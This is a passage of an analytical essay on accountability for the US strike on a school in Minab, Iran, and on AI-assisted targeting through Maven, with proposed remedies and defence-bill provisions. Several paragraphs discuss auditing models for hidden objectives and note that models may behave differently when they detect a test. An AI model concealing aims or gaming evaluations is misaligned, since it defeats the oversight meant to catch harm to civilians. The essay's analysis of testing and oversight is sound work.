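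A real gap in responsibility remains if engineers tested a system properly, the staff understood its limits and made every feasible check, and the system still recommended striking a school. Nobody would deserve punishment, just as nobody may deserve it when a well-maintained missile fails in flight. The government could still investigate the strike and pay the victims' families.

### The comparison with missile guidance

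One reply to Maoz's essay compares targeting software to a Tomahawk missile, and the comparison also applies to blame. If an officer can be held responsible for firing a missile without understanding its guidance, perhaps he can also be held responsible for approving a recommendation without understanding the model that made it.

The premise is right about missiles. Testers can state a missile's accuracy as the radius within which half of the shots land. If that radius is 10 metres and the nearest house is 400 metres from the target, an officer can judge the danger to the house without knowing the mathematics. It is also fair to blame him if he fires the missile in conditions where he knows it goes astray.

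The comparison works less well for software that recommends targets, because a missile only has to hit a point that someone has already chosen, and a miss is obvious. When the software recommends the wrong building, the strike still lands where it was aimed, and the military may never learn that the building was a clinic. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended strikes hit civilian buildings and the military finds out about two. Its recorded error rate will be 0.2 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. An officer who relied on that figure would overestimate the system's accuracy without having done anything wrong.

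A recommendation's reliability can also change as its data ages, even if nobody changes the software. A ranking can reflect priorities nobody intended, a problem with no close equivalent in a missile's guidance.

In one respect, though, an officer has more control over a recommendation than over a missile. Once he has launched a missile, he may be able to do little about a fault, but he can check a recommendation against a photograph or a second source before he decides. He can be blamed for failing to make that check even if he cannot see how the software works. In Minab, he would have learned more from seeing the building's walls and play area than from studying the model's parameters.

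The reply therefore succeeds for errors that officers can check, provided the armed forces investigate wrongful strikes, record the software failures they find, and tell other officers what went wrong.

### What followed the strike

The military normally assesses the effects of a notable strike in three phases, and it finished the first two within a week of the attack. By then, according to Cohen's sources, it was clear that the United States had hit the school. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Pentagon personnel knew within hours. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first.

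In March, the Pentagon assigned a general from outside CENTCOM to conduct what the Army calls a 15-6 investigation, an administrative inquiry to find facts and make recommendations. Kumar writes that an official told NPR it would establish "not if this happened, but how". Such an inquiry need not consider whether anyone committed a war crime. After American aircraft struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Few of those involved faced more than minor discipline.

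The general submitted his findings to CENTCOM in April. In July, a US official told Cohen that the delay since then was because the failures, which went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, needed further examination. Other sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the information from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although it could have helped commanders still ordering strikes on Iran.

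The third phase is the DIA's full intelligence review, which had still not begun in early July. The official's explanation was that the investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources disputed this, saying both could have gone ahead. The sources also offered a political explanation. In 2025, a third-phase DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said Pentagon leaders did not want that to happen again.

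Admiral Cooper has claimed that the school was an active cruise missile site, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that the strike was an honest mistake. If his claim were true, the site could have been a lawful target, but planners would still have had to weigh the lives of the children inside, and they apparently did not know there was a school. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds.

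Congress has responded to the strike mostly with letters. By mid-April, more than 120 Democratic members had asked whether the Pentagon would investigate it as a possible war crime, and 46 Democratic senators had separately asked Hegseth whether he was complying with rules to prevent war crimes. The 25 senators who wrote to Hegseth and Cooper in July said there was no justification for withholding "an unclassified accounting" of what happened. Trump told Fox News that week that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. He conceded that old intelligence might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

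The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from research institutes and human rights groups, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Human Rights Watch had asked for a hearing on how American forces distinguish civilians from combatants, which would need witnesses with inside knowledge of the process.

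In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release its investigation before the midterm elections on 3 November. The investigation had been nearly finished for months, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's story by the partisan outlet Crust News. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the investigation by early December.

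### The UN mission's finding

The most serious official finding so far came in mid-September from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press article in Gulf News. That does not mean the attackers knew children were inside.

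The mission concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). By counting recklessness as wilfulness, the mission took a wider view of the mental element than the American military does.

Rona notes that prosecutors normally use the charge of indiscriminate attack against attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. The mission's use of "indiscriminate" for a precise strike on one building makes sense if firing without properly checking what the building is counts as that kind of indifference. A court might not accept this reasoning, and it would require stronger proof than reasonable grounds. It would also have to identify a guilty person, while the mission's conclusion is about the United States.

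The same report has a similar finding on a strike that killed 22 people at a sports complex in Lamerd. CENTCOM denies carrying it out. The White House responded that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because of the Council's bias. But the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, including the killing of at least 221 children during its crackdown on protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Neither US response, as reported, addresses the evidence about target verification.

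The report is not legally binding, but courts could later use its findings. The mission urged the United States to compensate the victims in full. American forces have often made voluntary payments after such strikes without admitting fault. Kumar writes that these payments do not meet international standards for reparation.

### The machine's opacity and the government's secrecy

Bo warns that black-box systems could seriously hamper efforts to find out what went wrong in a strike and hold someone accountable. In Minab, the opacity of such systems has probably not been the main obstacle. To assign responsibility, investigators need to know who approved the building as a target, what that person's screen showed, who waived the warnings about old data, and whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile. They can learn this from database records, messages and interviews, without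 interpreting a neural network. The general who led the inquiry apparently had enough information to submit findings within about two months.

Some secrecy is justified. The two countries were still fighting, and a full account could reveal how American analysts watch Iranian bases. These are reasons to remove details from a report, but they do not explain keeping the findings from commanders who need them or timing their release around an election. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) argues that an inquiry should examine all available information on the weapon, regardless of classification. The government could do this and still publish an unclassified summary, as the senators requested.

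The model's opacity would be a greater obstacle for investigators if the fault lay in how it ranked targets. If Maven had ranked 50 depots first because striking them would block ambulances, for example, every record could be accurate and every officer could have followed the rules, so investigators might have to test the model or examine its inner workings to find the cause. Nothing public suggests that this happened in Iran, but nobody outside the government can rule it out while the Pentagon withholds what Maven recommended and what its users saw.

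## Proposed and adopted remedies

Researchers have barely begun to develop the methods investigators would need to find out whether Maven favoured depots beside ambulance routes, and Maoz's essay is partly an appeal to develop them. Other proposals respond to mistakes that are easier to see, such as a ten-year-old label on a school. Since the strike on Minab, the military has changed Maven, and members of Congress have drafted rules for military AI.

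### Maoz's proposals

Maoz wants to close the intention gap with a science of AI intentions that combines mechanistic interpretability with the neuroscience of how people form intentions. Neuroscientists in his field compare what people do and report with what happens in their brains beforehand. Researchers could study a targeting model in a similar way, with the advantage that they can record every number inside a neural network, change some of them and rerun the same decision.

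In the earlier example, the software ranks the 50 depots beside ambulance roads above 150 equally useful ones. Researchers might find a signal inside the model that tracks blocked roads, suppress it and repeat the ranking. If only 12 or 13 of those 50 depots stayed in the top 50, about the number expected by chance, the researchers would have good evidence that the model had counted blocked roads as a benefit. If the ranking did not change, they might have suppressed the wrong signal.

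Some evidence supports the interpretability half of this programme, including the Anthropic exercise in which teams with access to a model's internals and training data found its hidden objective. The value of adding neuroscience is less clear, because many of its methods exist to cope with noisy, partial recordings of brains. Maoz leads a research initiative on AI intentions, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a test that armed forces could use.

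He also suggests using "auditor" AIs to watch other systems for signs of unintended aims. An auditor could keep up with Maven and examine a whole ranking at once, which an officer approving one target at a time cannot do. It could detect that all 50 roadside depots had been ranked first, which would almost never happen by accident. But auditors can miss things, and models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a clean report would not prove that a system was safe.

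An auditor that read the same database as Maven would have found the building in Minab listed as naval and not flagged it. An auditor that compared the entry with recent images might have caught the mistake, but by checking facts rather than intentions.

Maoz proposes that Congress create a legal duty to test what AI systems intend as well as how well they perform. Suppose testers give a planner 100 scenarios, each with two munitions stores that are equally useful to strike, one near a hospital and one in open country. A planner that avoids harm will almost never choose the store near the hospital. One that ignores harm will choose it about 50 times, and one that treats harm as useful might choose it 85 times. All three could have the same 92 per cent success rate, so a performance test would not distinguish them.

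Congress could require tests like this without deciding whether machines have intentions, but it would have to define a failing result. This requirement would not have helped in Minab, because even a planner with good aims would have accepted the same false entry.

### Testing each component against people

*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong that compares targeting software to a Tomahawk missile, proposes that the military build its targeting process from small, specialised models and test each one separately. The military would use a model only if it outperformed people at the same task, under realistic conditions and against testers trying to defeat it, and would publish the error rates. Makers of medicines and airliner autopilots already have to produce this kind of evidence.

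This remedy addresses errors that nobody has measured. It also recognizes that human targeting can be opaque, since a commander who reads a briefing slide sees little of the evidence behind it. One suggested component would estimate collateral damage from current satellite images, and testers would measure how many protected buildings it missed. Another would apply the rules of engagement, and testers would try it on borderline cases.

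The component most relevant to Minab is a "temporal-currency checker", a program that checks only the age of intelligence. It would flag reference data older than the target's last confirmed status. The essay argues that the checker would probably have detected that the imagery predated the school's current layout.

The reported dates do not support this. A Washington Post reporter noted that the school's murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. The imagery, apparently from about 2019, was newer than both the school's layout and the military's label. A slightly different rule would have worked better:

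| Rule for raising a flag | Dates in Minab | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery is older than the last confirmed status | Imagery from about 2019, entry from before March 2016 | No flag |
| Nobody has confirmed the status within a year | Entry more than ten years old | Flag |
| A newer image contradicts the label | Murals by 2018, children in the yard in December 2025 | Flag, if the software recognises a school |

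The essay also assumes that the military had no check on the age of its intelligence. CNN's report that warnings were ignored contradicts this. A more accurate checker would not have changed the commanders' decision unless it also blocked the strike.

Testing the checker against people would be fairly simple. Testers could mix buildings whose use had changed, such as barracks that had become schools, with unchanged buildings, and give the same files to the program and to analysts. If a program misses 1 per cent of changed buildings, the chance that it misses none of *n* such buildings is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299. Testers would therefore need about 300 changed buildings without a miss to be reasonably confident that the true miss rate was below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1 per cent.

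A human baseline for civilian deaths is much harder to establish. Airwars' figures for the two years before Maven reached Somalia come to 0.39 civilian deaths per American strike, but US Africa Command has admitted none for that period. Software could be fairly dangerous and still improve on Airwars' rate, but it could not improve on zero. To agree on whether AI had reduced civilian deaths, the two sides would first have to agree on how to count them.

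Publishing results would at least put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI makes strikes more accurate. One military objection to full publication is that an enemy who learned that a certain kind of netting defeated a detector would use it. The Pentagon could publish overall error rates and give the details only to Congress and independent testers.

The analyst's 2019 note, which was correct but went unseen, suggests that a process can also fail when its individual parts work. To find such failures, testers would have to examine the whole process, for example by planting 100 false entries in a practice database and counting how many reached final approval.

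### What the military changed in Maven

By September 2026, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

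These changes address the false entry much more directly than Maoz's proposals do. A check for inconsistencies can be far more useful than a warning about age. Suppose that software compares the 600 targets in the earlier example with recent images, catches five of the six schools and clinics among them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other targets. It would flag about 35 targets, and one in seven flags would identify a real mistake, compared with one in 100 age warnings. Reviewers could examine 35 targets properly, although the software would still miss one school or clinic.

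The value of open-source information depends on how analysts use it. Defense One (2026) reported in March that Maven already combined classified databases with open sources, such as social media posts that hint at where enemy forces are moving. The same kind of search could have found the Minab school's website. An enemy could also protect a barracks by creating a website for a fake school, so a flag from such a search should lead a person to investigate the target, not remove it automatically. Pentagon officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself.

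Stricter refreshing of target entries could matter most. As Albergotti points out, reviewers who did not compare new photographs with old ones had little reason to doubt the Minab entry. Requiring this comparison for every fixed target would probably have revealed the school. Public accounts do not show whether the new procedures require the comparison, or whether a commander in a hurry can still disregard the result.

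The difficulty is that the military has responded to overreliance on AI by giving AI more to do. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Each new flag gives those people more to read. Some CENTCOM staff had already relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, and a real check could encourage them to look even less closely themselves. Such a misunderstanding could spread widely, because more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

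This is a reason to test the new features rather than reject them. Software that compares an entry with a recent photograph adds evidence that three people could not get from reading the entry alone. The military has not published any results for the new checks. Palantir has a commercial interest in presenting the checks favourably, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company as emphasising civilian protection while it prepares for a divided Washington.

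Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. An analyst who sees a flag can drop a school from one strike plan, but the false entry will remain in the database. Suppose that five plans are drawn up using that entry over several years, and that the new checks have a 90 per cent chance of catching the mistake each time. The chance of catching it all five times is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one plan includes the school. Correcting the entry once, before the first plan, would remove the risk from all five.

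Maven cannot edit the database because a mistake by its image software could then become an official fact and mislead every other user. It would be safer to send each flag to the agency responsible for the entry and suspend the target until someone there had confirmed or corrected the entry. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times identified the missed 2019 note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have addressed both and required no AI.

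### A mandatory pause and more reviewers

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) proposes that Congress require a pause after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would stop using the AI system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed level of failure. The Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

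This rule could not have saved the school in Minab, because it would have taken effect only after the strike, but it might have protected other buildings wrongly listed as targets. American forces struck about 12,000 of their first 13,000 targets after the first day, and Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

A pause would also hamper military operations, since Maven supported almost all of the strikes. How much would depend on which missions count as comparable. If the rule had covered only planned strikes on fixed buildings, American forces could have continued to use Maven against missile launchers while they rechecked the buildings. The rule would also need someone outside the chain of command to decide when evidence is credible. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, and an enemy would have reason to invent or exaggerate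 civilian deaths to stop an effective system.

If the civilian-protection staff whom Hegseth cut were restored, more people could catch mistakes before a strike. The new software would also be more useful. In the earlier example, ten specialists at CENTCOM could each review three or four of the 35 flagged targets, while the one who remained at the start of the war would have had all 35. They would have to check fresh sources as well as the existing entries. As of early December, the Pentagon was not known to have restored the posts.

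Legislators could also require regular reports on AI's part in strikes. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reports. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon had published no findings that would answer them. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urged Congress to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Under a reporting requirement, the Pentagon would have to provide information regardless of which party wanted to ask for it. The reports would not prevent a first mistake, but if they included how often people rejected Maven's recommendations, they would give outsiders some evidence of whether human approval was working.

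### The defence bill for 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so it is one of the few reliable ways to turn such proposals into law. The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many encourage faster adoption, but the act also created a steering committee of senior officials to develop policy on matters including AI evaluation.

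The drafts for fiscal 2027 go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to strike, which would remove much of the doubt about whether the policy covers Maven. The Senate committee's version, which Liang describes, would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and specify what systems must provide, including ways for people to supervise and stop them.

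| Provision | Committee | Possible effect on the Minab error |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI policy to target development | House | Training might have taught staff that Maven did not check for old intelligence |
| Test systems in realistic conditions | Senate | Might have exposed the missing check, if the tests included false entries |
| Keep records of target-selection data and logic | Senate | Would have helped investigators but not stopped the strike |
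| Collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Senate | Might have warned staff, if users had reported earlier false entries |

The requirement to record a system's "logic" is difficult to apply to a language model, because the reasons it writes may not be the real ones. A more useful record would preserve the exact model, its instructions and the data it received, so that investigators could change one fact and run the model again. Such a record and the collection of reports on unintended behaviour would both help with the hidden aims that worry Maoz.

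The Senate committee's draft would assign the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the office would have more systems to test with less money.

Senate Democrats introduced several bills in the weeks around the committee's vote. The committee took most of its text from one by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added large parts of another by Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Its draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but leaves out Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Neither committee's provisions, as reported, include an automatic pause after civilian deaths.

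The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the Reed and Coons text, so the AI rules had some support in both parties. On 14 July, Democrats blocked the defense policy bill from advancing in the Senate over the administration's handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version later that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

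In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on legislators to include strong safeguards in the final act. No final version appears to have become law by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass one before its term ends on 3 January 2027.
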